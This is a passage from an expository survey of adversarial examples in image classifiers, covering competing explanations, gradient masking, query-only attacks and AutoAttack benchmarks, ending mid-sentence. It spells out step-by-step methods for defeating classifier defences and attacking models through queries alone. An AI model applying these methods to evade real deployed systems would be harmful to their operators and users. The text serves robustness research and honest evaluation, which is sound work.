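Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, began by objecting to the linear argument. An attacker can shift a linear score further when there are more pixels, but the score itself grows just as fast if the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions. To test this, they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the plane with the widest gap between two classes, to separate MNIST 3s from 7s at 28 by 28 pixels and again at 200 by 200, about 50 times as many pixels. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took an ℓ2 perturbation of 4.6 at the lower resolution and 31 at the higher one, a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. The experiment shows that higher resolution alone does not make a classifier more vulnerable, but it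 does not test images with more independent detail, because enlarging a picture mostly adds pixels that repeat their neighbours.

Tanay and Griffin also showed that linear behaviour is not sufficient for adversarial examples, by constructing a problem on which a linear classifier has none. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. The classifier, an SVM, ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. To change the label of a black image, an attacker has to lighten the right half past grey, and a person would then see the image change class too.

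Their own explanation starts from the fact that images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. The angle of a decision boundary along a direction of low variance has almost no effect on accuracy, so a boundary that tilts along such a direction can run very close to all the data and still separate the classes well. A small step in that direction then crosses the boundary, while a random step of the same size rarely does.

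When a linear boundary passes midway between the means of two classes, its distance from each mean is D cos θ. Here D is half the distance between the means, and θ is the angle between the line joining the means and the line perpendicular to the boundary. Tilting the boundary from θ = 9° to θ = 81° reduces its distance from each mean from 0.99D to 0.16D. Tanay and Griffin calculated that such a tilt changes 0.2% of the labels when the data are normally distributed and the variance along the tilt is a millionth of the variance in the original direction.

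Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilted boundary to overfitting. They trained SVMs on the 3s and 7s with seven strengths of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small. The angle θ was 4° with the strongest regularisation and 83° with the weakest. With the strongest, the perturbations were clearly visible and looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7. Test error was lowest at an intermediate strength. As the regularisation weakened beyond that point, training error approached zero, test error rose, and the perturbations became faint and noise-like, similar to those that fool GoogLeNet. They therefore hypothesised that adversarial examples in deep networks also come from overfitting, and that a suitable form of regularisation might remove them.

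This hypothesis has not held up well as a full account. When Tanay and Griffin trained the SVM on data rescaled so that every direction had equal variance, its test error fell slightly, yet perturbations of size 10⁻¹⁸ could change its labels. A boundary can therefore tilt severely without raising test error. They also conceded that nobody knew how to regularise deep networks effectively. The hypothesis also has difficulty explaining why adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on different images, since each network should tilt its boundary to fit the chance features of its own training set.

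The geometric explanation may be right even if overfitting is not the main cause. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt of the decision boundary. The loss gradient is generally perpendicular to the boundary, so after adversarial training it should point along directions in which real images vary. That would explain why perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks stay closer to the data.

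### High-dimensional geometry

In the tilting explanation, adversarial examples lie just outside the region where data occur. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) showed in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*) that they can also occur inside it. The researchers generated points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and trained networks to tell which sphere a point came from. After training on 50 million points, a ReLU network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million new ones.

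Gilmer and colleagues attacked this network with a version of PGD that returns the point to its original sphere after every step, so the altered point keeps its correct label. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

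They explained this with a theorem. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong, and d the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. In n dimensions, whatever the classifier, d is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. The errors are furthest from everything else when they all lie together in a cap around one pole. On an ordinary sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions, a cap with 1% of the surface starts at a height of 0.98, near the pole. In 500 dimensions, it starts at a height of only 0.10, because almost all of the surface lies close to the equator. A typical point is then about 0.10 away from an error. To double that distance, the classifier would have to cut its error rate from 1% to less than 2 in a million.

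Sixty networks with different architectures and amounts of training data came close to this limit. An eight-layer network with 29 million parameters followed nearly the same curve as a much simpler one with a single hidden layer and squared activations.

The simpler network also shows how a tiny error rate can persist. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, Σᵢ αᵢzᵢ² = 1, where z is a rotated copy of the input. The network classifies every point correctly only if all 500 coefficients αᵢ lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones, although most of its coefficients were outside this range. For a typical point the deviations cancel in the sum, but an attacker can move the point towards the directions with the worst coefficients. With unlimited training data, the same network learned to classify every point correctly and had no adversarial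 examples.

A classifier on the spheres can therefore become more robust only by making fewer errors. Gilmer and colleagues also conclude, which matters for detection, that adversarial examples have no property that sets them apart from other errors, since most errors on the spheres are close to some correctly classified point. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves related bounds for class boundaries of any shape, provided each class takes up enough of the space.

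The difficulty is that real images are not spread evenly over a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues checked this on MNIST by constructing artificial sets of errors, each consisting of everything beyond a flat boundary:

| Error set on MNIST | Error rate | Average ℓ2 distance to an error |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond a boundary across the direction of highest variance | 1% | 6.59 |
| Beyond a boundary across a direction of low variance | 0.01% | 0.084 |
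| Ordinary convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues | 1.4% | 5.0 |

The adversarially trained network makes twice as many errors as the ordinary one, yet its errors are almost four times as far away. The 5.0 comes from attacks, so the true distance is probably somewhat smaller. So the error rate on MNIST only loosely constrains robustness, and the theorem does not explain why ordinary training produces networks near the least robust end of the possible range. The low-variance boundary in the second row is an extreme case of the tilt that Tanay and Griffin described.

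Even on the spheres, the theorem applies only to a classifier that makes errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method and argues that it gives an almost perfect classifier on the spheres from a modest amount of data, with almost no adversarial errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that high-dimensional geometry alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples, since real data may have much more structure than a uniform sphere.

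### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many adversarial examples exploit patterns that really do predict the label, whereas the accounts above treat these examples as mistakes. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning that the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation of every input. A useful feature that is not robustly useful is called non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, even if people can't see the feature or an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label.

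They tested this by training a network on images whose labels looked wrong:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, and perturb the image slightly until the classifier assigns it to that class.
3. Label the perturbed image with the target class. To a person, a picture of a dog now has the label "cat".
4. Train a new classifier on these images only, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

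One version of the experiment used random target classes, and the other used a fixed rule, such as moving every class to the next one. The fixed rule gives the stricter test, because a classifier that learned from the visible content would learn to call dogs cats and would get the unaltered test images wrong. A classifier can do better than chance on those images only if the perturbations contain patterns that also indicate the target class in ordinary images.

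In a published reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) quotes the original result for the fixed rule. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the new classifier labelled 43.7% of test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to build a training set that kept only the features this network relied on. Ordinary training on that set produced a classifier with good robust accuracy, which suggests that vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method.

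This account explains transfer well, since networks trained on different samples of the same kind of data should learn many of the same predictive patterns. It also implies that a network must give up useful information to be robust.

Ilyas and colleagues analysed two classes with normal distributions and found that vulnerability arises when the data vary by different amounts in different directions. For example, suppose that one feature has class means of 1 and −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and that an independent second feature has class means of 0.1 and −0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A classifier using only the first feature is right 84% of the time, and its boundary is at a distance of 1 from each class mean. The best classifier using both features gives the second 40 times as much weight as the first. It is right 98.7% of the time, but its boundary is only 0.12 from each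 mean. The boundary has tilted along a direction of low variance because that direction is informative, not because of overfitting. Tanay and Griffin had accepted that some tilts like this improve accuracy, but thought that the tilts in deep networks were different.

Some of the replies questioned the relabelling experiment. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that robust features could account for a small part of the accuracy in the version with random targets, because the perturbations also shift these features slightly towards the target class. This objection is weaker for the version with a fixed rule, because the visible content there favours the wrong answer.

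Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful patterns. He trained ten additional ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 and looked for perturbations that pushed the target network towards a wrong class while the other ten kept giving the correct one. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, this attack fooled the target network on 98.6% of images, nearly as often as ordinary PGD at 99.6%. The PGD examples also made a freshly trained network choose the same wrong class 52.1% of the time, but Nakkiran's did so only 0.8% of the time. He then repeated the relabelling experiment with both kinds of example:

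| Attack used to make the training images | Correct label on test images | Label shifted by the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The classifiers trained on Nakkiran's examples learned from the visible content and got almost every test image wrong. Adversarial examples without useful patterns are therefore easy to produce, although ordinary PGD usually doesn't produce them.

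Nakkiran also gave an example in which the data have no fragile patterns to learn. Each image was all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A linear classifier can solve this task and be almost completely robust. When a ResNet18 was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. Tanay and Griffin had found the same effect with a linear SVM on their half-black, half-white images, after turning 5% of them into pure noise. Overfitting can evidently cause adversarial examples in deep networks too, at least when the labels are noisy.

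In their response, published with Nakkiran's comment, Ilyas and colleagues said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Their main thesis requires only that some do, because fixing the bugs in a model will not remove those. They added that Nakkiran's examples strengthen the link between useful features and transfer, since a new network also learned nothing useful from the examples that failed to transfer. Both points seem right. They also claimed that networks trained under the fixed rule learn more from the perturbations than from the visible content. This fits Nakkiran's ℓ2 results for PGD but not his ℓ∞ results, where the networks more often answered with the shifted label.

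Ilyas and colleagues measured how useful features were only for networks trained to predict labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that a truly useful feature should remain useful under other ways of training, and disputes that non-robust features do. If the paper is right, non-robust features may be patterns that suit one kind of training, not general properties of the images. That would weaken Ilyas and colleagues' broader claim about the data, but ordinary classifiers would be just as vulnerable.

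### Superposition

None of these explanations describes what happens inside the network. Researchers who study this often treat a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. (Ilyas and colleagues use the word differently, to mean any function of the input.) A layer with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 perpendicular directions. But if most features are absent from most inputs, the layer can store many more than 20 features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

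The price is interference. If feature i has strength aᵢ and unit direction vᵢ, the network's reading of feature j is

aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ).

The sum is usually small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. Suppose 100 other features each overlap with the target feature by 0.1, and the attacker can change the strength of any feature by at most 0.05. The attacker can then raise the reading of the target feature by 0.55, compared with 0.05 if the features did not overlap. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear explanation, but superposition gives a reason why the network responds to so many irrelevant inputs.

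Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this with small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They trained 30 networks on data of varying sparsity, since sparser data lead a network to store more features per dimension. They attacked each network with one gradient step, using an ℓ2 budget of 10% of the average input size, and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Vulnerability rose with superposition, and the correlation was about 0.99 when the attacks targeted individual features. Vulnerability showed one clear dip, where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

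In the reverse test, adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension at a given sparsity. In one pair of networks compared in detail, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference between features as the adversarially trained one. Both the training and the main tests used one-step attacks, so the size of the gain in robustness is uncertain.

For a larger network, Gorton and Lewis used ResNet18 models trained on ImageNet, one normally and the others adversarially with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. Nobody can count the features in such a network directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The more robust the network, the better the autoencoder reconstructed its activations with a fixed number of features. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition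 and could not think of another cause. But the activations of robust networks may simply vary along fewer directions, which would also make them easier to reconstruct.

Gorton and Lewis also counted the dictionary features that each image activated. In the last of the network's four main stages, the average was 126 for unaltered images, 128 for FGSM images and 351 for PGD images. This fits the idea that strong attacks work by activating many features at once, though it does not show that the extra features caused the errors. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they had no way to change superposition in a real network and see whether its robustness changed, so they could not measure how much superposition contributes to vulnerability to attack.

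Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) made more precise predictions in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, which first appeared in late 2025 as *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In their synthetic task, each group of inputs provides evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. This lets them recompute the correct label after an attack and count only real errors. The network is linear and passes the input through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes, which forces superposition.

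For this network they derived the best ℓ2 perturbation for turning class j into class k:

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ),

where Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input and wₖ is the direction from which the network reads class k. The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with this formula for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In a linear network, the formula is simply the gradient of the difference between two scores, so PGD should roughly follow it with or without superposition.

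The comparison with an uncompressed network is more convincing. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network stored the classes in perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples at any perturbation size. An attacker could still change the output, but only by altering the input in a way that also changed the correct answer.

Stevinson and colleagues used the same task to test directly whether attacks transfer between networks. They varied how the inputs were correlated and trained networks from different random starting points. With uncorrelated inputs, the networks arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. A correlation pattern that linked all the classes made every network arrange them in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred.

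They then trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer before the final classification. For each successful attack, they compared the perturbation's effect on the scores of the uninvolved classes with the effect predicted from the overlap between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. The effect was strongest in networks that few people would use, since the 2-dimensional CIFAR-10 network classified only 58.7% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 89.3% for the 10-dimensional one. The 10-dimensional network still had adversarial examples, because the comparison used only successful attacks, but the overlap between its class directions predicted little about them.

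Stronger weight decay had a similar effect in a network without a narrow layer. It reduced the number of dimensions that the network actually used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. This complicates Tanay and Griffin's hope that regularisation would remove adversarial examples, although the correlation measures how well interference predicts an attack, not how easily the attack succeeds. Stevinson and colleagues state that their experiments show that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

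In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, a preprint from August 2026, Elimadi proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition because it makes a network drop non-robust features, leaving fewer features to store. He used the same kind of small network as Gorton and Lewis, but multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6.0 and the other 70, which stood for non-robust features, by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70 at all four sparsity levels tested, while the ordinary network dropped none at the two highest levels.

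The design makes this outcome likely. The attack budget was a tenth of the average input size, which depends mostly on the strong features. At the highest sparsity, the budget is roughly 1, about five times the largest value a weak feature can take, so the attack can swamp any weak feature. The network also reconstructs its input instead of classifying it, so no feature is "useful" in Ilyas and colleagues' sense. The result shows that the proposed mechanism can work, but whether it operates in image classifiers is still open.

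### Which explanations fit together

Most of these explanations describe different parts of the same process. A pattern with low variance can help predict the label, a network that uses it will tilt its decision boundary, and the network may store the pattern in a direction that overlaps with others. The table shows how well each explanation accounts for three common observations.

| Explanation | Transfer between networks | Noise-like perturbations | Effect of adversarial training |
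|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Networks trained on the same task learn similar weights | Poorly explained, since linear models on MNIST can have visible, digit-like perturbations | Leads to larger margins or smaller weights |
| Boundary tilting | Poorly explained if overfitting causes the tilt | Low-variance directions consist mostly of fine detail | May remove the tilt, though this is a conjecture |
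| High-dimensional geometry | Not explained, since the theorem does not fix where the errors lie | Not explained | On MNIST, robustness rose without fewer errors, which the theorem alone does not predict |
| Non-robust features | Networks learn the same predictive patterns | The patterns predict the label but mean nothing to people | Stops the network from relying on these patterns |
| Superposition | Similar data lead to similar interference | The attack changes many unrelated features at once | Reduces interference, in small networks at least |

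Researchers mainly disagree about whether the fragile directions carry real information or are artifacts of training. Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues and by Nakkiran show that both kinds exist on CIFAR-10, and that an attacker can choose which kind to use.

That choice matters for uncertainty estimates based on disagreement between networks. Nakkiran's examples fool one network while others still give the correct label, so a group of networks would disagree and could flag them. Ordinary PGD examples are harder to catch this way because a second network makes the same mistake about half the time.

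## Why gradient attacks can overstate robustness, and attacks that only query the model

FGSM, PGD and the CW attack all use a gradient to decide how to change an input, so gradient masking can make a model look robust to them when it is not. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) lists ways this can happen: the gradient may be too small, be too noisy or point in the wrong direction. Designers can mask gradients deliberately, but they often do it without noticing.

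### Saturated losses and badly chosen steps

Most attacks increase the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient with respect to the input is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σᵢ≠ᵧ pᵢ∇zᵢ,

where y is the correct class, the p's are probabilities and the z's are the scores before the softmax. When a network is nearly certain of the correct label, p_y is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so every term is tiny.

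For example, suppose the correct class leads by 5 points in a two-class network. The wrong class has a probability of 0.0067, which leaves the attack a gradient to follow. Multiplying all the scores by 40 doesn't change the label of any input, so the network is exactly as robust as before. But the lead is now 200 points, and the wrong class has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. Single-precision arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the gradient becomes zero too.

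Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. The network classified 81.3% of unaltered images correctly and 79.7% under a gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss. With a loss that doesn't saturate, the same type of attack lowered its accuracy to 41.2%. Their loss divides the margin by another difference between scores:

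(maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by 40 leaves this ratio unchanged. They call it the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss.

A margin-based loss contains one term for the correct class and one for its strongest rival. If one term has a much larger gradient, it largely determines the direction of the attack, which can weaken the attack. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) tested 17 adversarially trained defences with an attack designed for this problem. For six of them, accuracy was more than 2% lower than under the best previous single attack.

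PGD can also fail because of its step size. If the steps are too large, it jumps over peaks in the loss, and if they are too small, it runs out of steps before reaching one. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD (APGD) begins with steps of 2ε. At set points, if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best input so far. Across 43 defended networks, ordinary PGD with a good fixed step size left an average accuracy of 54.8% with the cross-entropy loss, and APGD left 54.0%. With the DLR loss, the figures were 50.5% and 48.5%. Changing the loss therefore lowered accuracy more than switching from PGD to APGD did.

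### Repairing the gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on masked gradients. The paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, mostly by using a better gradient.

Thermometer encoding is an example of a step that blocks gradient attacks because it has no useful derivative. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Changing 0.66 to 0.68 doesn't change the code, and changing it to 0.71 flips one digit. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, although larger changes still affect the network's answer.

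The remedy is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence to compute the output, but substitutes a similar smooth function when propagating the gradient back. For thermometer encoding, a ramp replaces each jump. If a defence cleans the image with a function g that changes it only slightly, the attacker can treat g as the identity on the way back:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x).

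The gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps. Using the smooth function in both the forward and backward passes works much worse, because the attack then optimises against a different model.

Other defences make random choices at prediction time. A gradient from one random draw tells the attacker how to fool that draw, and the next draw may undo the effect. Expectation over transformation (EOT) instead attacks the average prediction. If t is a random transformation of the input, the attacker maximises L(E[f(t(x))], y) and uses the fact that

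∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))].

The attacker can therefore estimate the gradient of the average prediction by averaging gradients over several draws. Many implementations average the gradients of the loss instead, a slightly different objective. If two draws assign the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss of the average prediction is 0.69 and the average loss is 1.20.

One defence randomly resized each image and then padded it in a random position, which allows about 12,500 combinations. Its designers thought that attacking many combinations at once was computationally impossible. Expectation over transformation (EOT) only has to sample a few combinations at each step, and it reduced accuracy to zero even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image in ten out of ten trials.

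| Defence | What blocked the gradient | Accuracy its designers reported | Accuracy after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | Step function | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding images from clean patches and similar transformations, ImageNet | No derivative, and randomness | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
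| PixelDefend, which moves images towards likelier ones, CIFAR-10 | A very long chain of computation | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding even seems to have made adversarial training less effective. Mądry and colleagues' network, which doesn't use the encoding, kept 47% accuracy at the same budget. Their training method and a related one were the two defences that didn't mask gradients, and Athalye and colleagues could not lower the accuracy claimed for either.

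The seven broken methods included a detector that measures how an input's distances to its neighbours are distributed. It missed high-confidence adversarial examples even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector and attacked only the underlying classifier. Its designers had tried an attack aimed at the detector, and when that attack failed, they concluded that the detector was hard to evade.

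### Signs of masking

Athalye and colleagues treat it as a sign that a gradient attack may be overstating robustness when a one-step attack beats an iterated one, when an attack without access to the weights beats one with it, or when random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. The paper that introduced thermometer encoding had already reported a case of the second sign. Examples transferred from another network lowered accuracy to 67%, while the paper's white-box attack, which had access to the weights, left it at 80%.

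A simple check is to remove the limit on the size of the perturbation. An attacker who can change every pixel by any amount can turn any image into any other, so accuracy should fall to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which studies networks that read marks on ballots, found that an iterated attack without a limit still left one network with 16% accuracy.

Passing such checks doesn't prove that a network is robust. *Imbalanced Gradients* reports that these checks don't detect the imbalance it describes. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes fully differentiable networks that keep 80% to 90% accuracy under standard PGD, although other attacks break them completely.

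### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker who can only query a model avoids some of these problems because they never use its internal gradient. If the model returns scores or probabilities, the attacker can estimate a gradient from how these change with the input. *ZOO* (Chen, 2017) does this one input value at a time. A full estimate needs two queries per value, which is 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image and over 500,000 for a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels. ZOO reduces the number of queries by updating only selected values and by searching for a lower-resolution perturbation.

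Changing all the values at once is cheaper. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) uses a method called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA):

1. Draw n random vectors v whose entries are all 1 or −1.
2. For each v, query the model at x + σv and x − σv, where σ is a small number, and divide the difference in loss by 2σ.
3. Multiply each v by its result and average over all n. This is the gradient estimate.
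4. Take a step along the estimate, return to the budget if necessary, and repeat.

Each step costs 2n queries. Natural evolution strategies (NES), which *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) uses, draws the directions from a normal distribution instead. For a loss F and normally distributed u,

∇E[F(x + σu)] = E[F(x + σu)u] / σ.

The right-hand side contains only values of the loss, so the method works even where F has no derivative. In effect, the attacker follows the gradient of a smoothed version of the loss. The 2018 SPSA paper suggests that the choice between such methods matters relatively little.

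Researchers also use these attacks to check for masking. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) ran 40 steps of SPSA with a batch size of 8,192, which takes at least 327,680 evaluations per image. The network kept 64.9% accuracy under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD, so the paper concluded that masking did not explain the network's robustness. This comparison didn't show that either figure was close to the true robust accuracy. Croce and Hein later measured 56.0% on a network from the same paper.

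### Walking along the boundary

Some models return only a label. The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), starts from an input that the model already gets wrong and brings it closer to the original:

1. Find any misclassified starting image, such as random noise.
2. Propose a small random move, combined with a small move towards the original image.
3. Query the label. Keep the new image if it is still wrong, and discard it otherwise.
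4. Adjust the size of the moves according to how often they succeed, and repeat.

Every proposal costs one query, and the attacker throws many of them away. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, get more information from each label by estimating the direction of the boundary:

1. Search along the line between the original and the misclassified image for the point where the label changes. Each query halves the remaining interval, so ten queries locate the point to within a thousandth of the distance.
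2. From that point, make n small random moves and query the label after each.
3. Add up the moves that led to a wrong label and subtract those that led to the correct one. The total points roughly perpendicular to the boundary, into the misclassified side.
4. Move in that direction, search back towards the original, and repeat.

Each round uses n queries, plus those needed to search for the boundary and for a suitable step length. Chen and colleagues report that the attack needed significantly fewer queries than several earlier label-only attacks.

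Both attacks finish close to the decision boundary, where a threshold on uncertainty would easily catch the result. However, the attacker can choose what counts as success, and *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* notes that the Boundary Attack is very flexible in this respect. If a system abstains on uncertain inputs, the attacker can see when it abstains and count only wrong answers as successes.

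### Random search

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, dispense with gradient estimates altogether. For an ℓ∞ budget, their attack works roughly as follows:

1. Begin with a perturbation that changes pixels by the full ε.
2. Pick a square at a random position and set each colour channel inside it to +ε or −ε from the original.
3. Query the scores. Keep the change if it reduces the margin between the correct class and its strongest rival.
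4. Repeat with squares that become smaller on a fixed schedule, until the label changes or the queries run out.

Each attempt needs one query. On ImageNet networks, the untargeted attack needed between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier ℓ∞ attack. It doesn't rely on local slopes, so gradient masking doesn't affect it in the usual way. But it does need scores that change. If the model returns probabilities that have rounded to exactly 1 and 0, small improvements don't show up in the scores that this attack and SPSA use. This rounding doesn't affect a label-only attack.

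### Query attacks on a piecewise-linear classifier

A ReLU network is exactly linear within each region of its input space. If both of SPSA's queries fall in the same region and the attacker measures the margin between two scores, each difference gives the exact slope in that direction. The only error comes from testing too few directions. For a linear function of d values, the estimate has a cosine similarity with the true gradient of about

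1 / √(1 + (d − 1)/n).

On CIFAR-10, this is 0.13 with 50 directions and 0.85 with 8,192. A poor estimate can still work over many steps because the errors partly cancel.

When the two queries fall in different regions, the result blends their slopes, which is sometimes an advantage. For example, the single unit max(0, t) has zero gradient at t = −0.01, so PGD gets no direction from it. Queries 0.05 to either side return 0.04 and 0, which gives a slope of 0.4. A wide enough σ therefore reveals a rise that the local gradient does not, but it also averages out fine detail.

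The boundary between two classes is flat within each region and bends where regions meet. HopSkipJump can estimate the perpendicular to a flat piece well if its test moves stay in one region, but near a bend it averages over several pieces. The Boundary Attack moves from piece to piece, and Square Attack's large changes can cross many regions at once. None of these methods can prove that a region contains no adversarial example, because they only sample points.

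An attacker who has the weights can do better. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) describes an attack that reads off the linear function that holds in a region and solves for the smallest successful change inside it. The paper calls this attack gradient-free because it doesn't descend a loss on the network. Many researchers use the same term for SPSA or Square Attack because these attacks have no access to the weights, so the term alone doesn't show how much access to the model an attack requires.

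### AutoAttack

Since different attacks fail on different models, Croce and Hein combined four of them into AutoAttack, which needs no tuning:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD on a targeted version of the DLR loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which uses gradients of the scores to look for the smallest change that alters the label, also aimed at nine classes.
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

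The gradient attacks take 100 steps per run. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from published defences. All but one had lower accuracy under AutoAttack than the original papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight of those. Each component attack failed badly on at least one network, except APGD on the DLR loss, which was never more than 12 points from the best attack. One CIFAR-10 network had 89.5% accuracy under APGD on cross-entropy but 0% under APGD on the DLR loss. On another network, FAB never succeeded, while Square Attack reduced accuracy from 79.3% to 20.4%.

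Square Attack was also the strongest component on all nine MNIST networks. The network from Mądry and colleagues kept 90.6% accuracy under both versions of APGD and 88.6% under Square Attack, which is a mild sign of gradient masking by Athalye and colleagues' criteria.

For defences that use randomness, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step and made Square Attack accept a change only if it helped on average over 20 queries. They left out FAB because its examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation can undo them. Accuracy fell below the reported figure for all nine randomised models, and by more than 10 points for seven.

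AutoAttack tests only whether the predicted label changes, so it does not measure the model's uncertainty. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test and do not claim that it finds every weakness.

### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended image classifiers by robust accuracy, which is their accuracy under AutoAttack or a lower figure if another attack is known to produce one. To keep the tests reliable, it excludes models that use randomness or an optimisation loop at prediction time, including Bayesian networks that sample their weights for each prediction.

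As of April 2026, the best confirmed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 73.7%, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The network that achieved it, published in 2024, classifies 93.7% of unaltered images correctly. Its designers trained it adversarially with 300 million additional synthetic images. The network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.0% on the same test. On CIFAR-100, the best figure is 42.7%. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for the 8/255 budget, none published after 2024. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may have stopped submitting models.

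ImageNet tests usually allow 4/255. *MeanSparse* (2024) reported 59.64% under AutoAttack, just above an earlier record of 59.56%. MeanSparse takes an adversarially trained network and suppresses small variations in its internal features. That operation blocks gradients, and attacks with BPDA have since lowered the results of the same method elsewhere:

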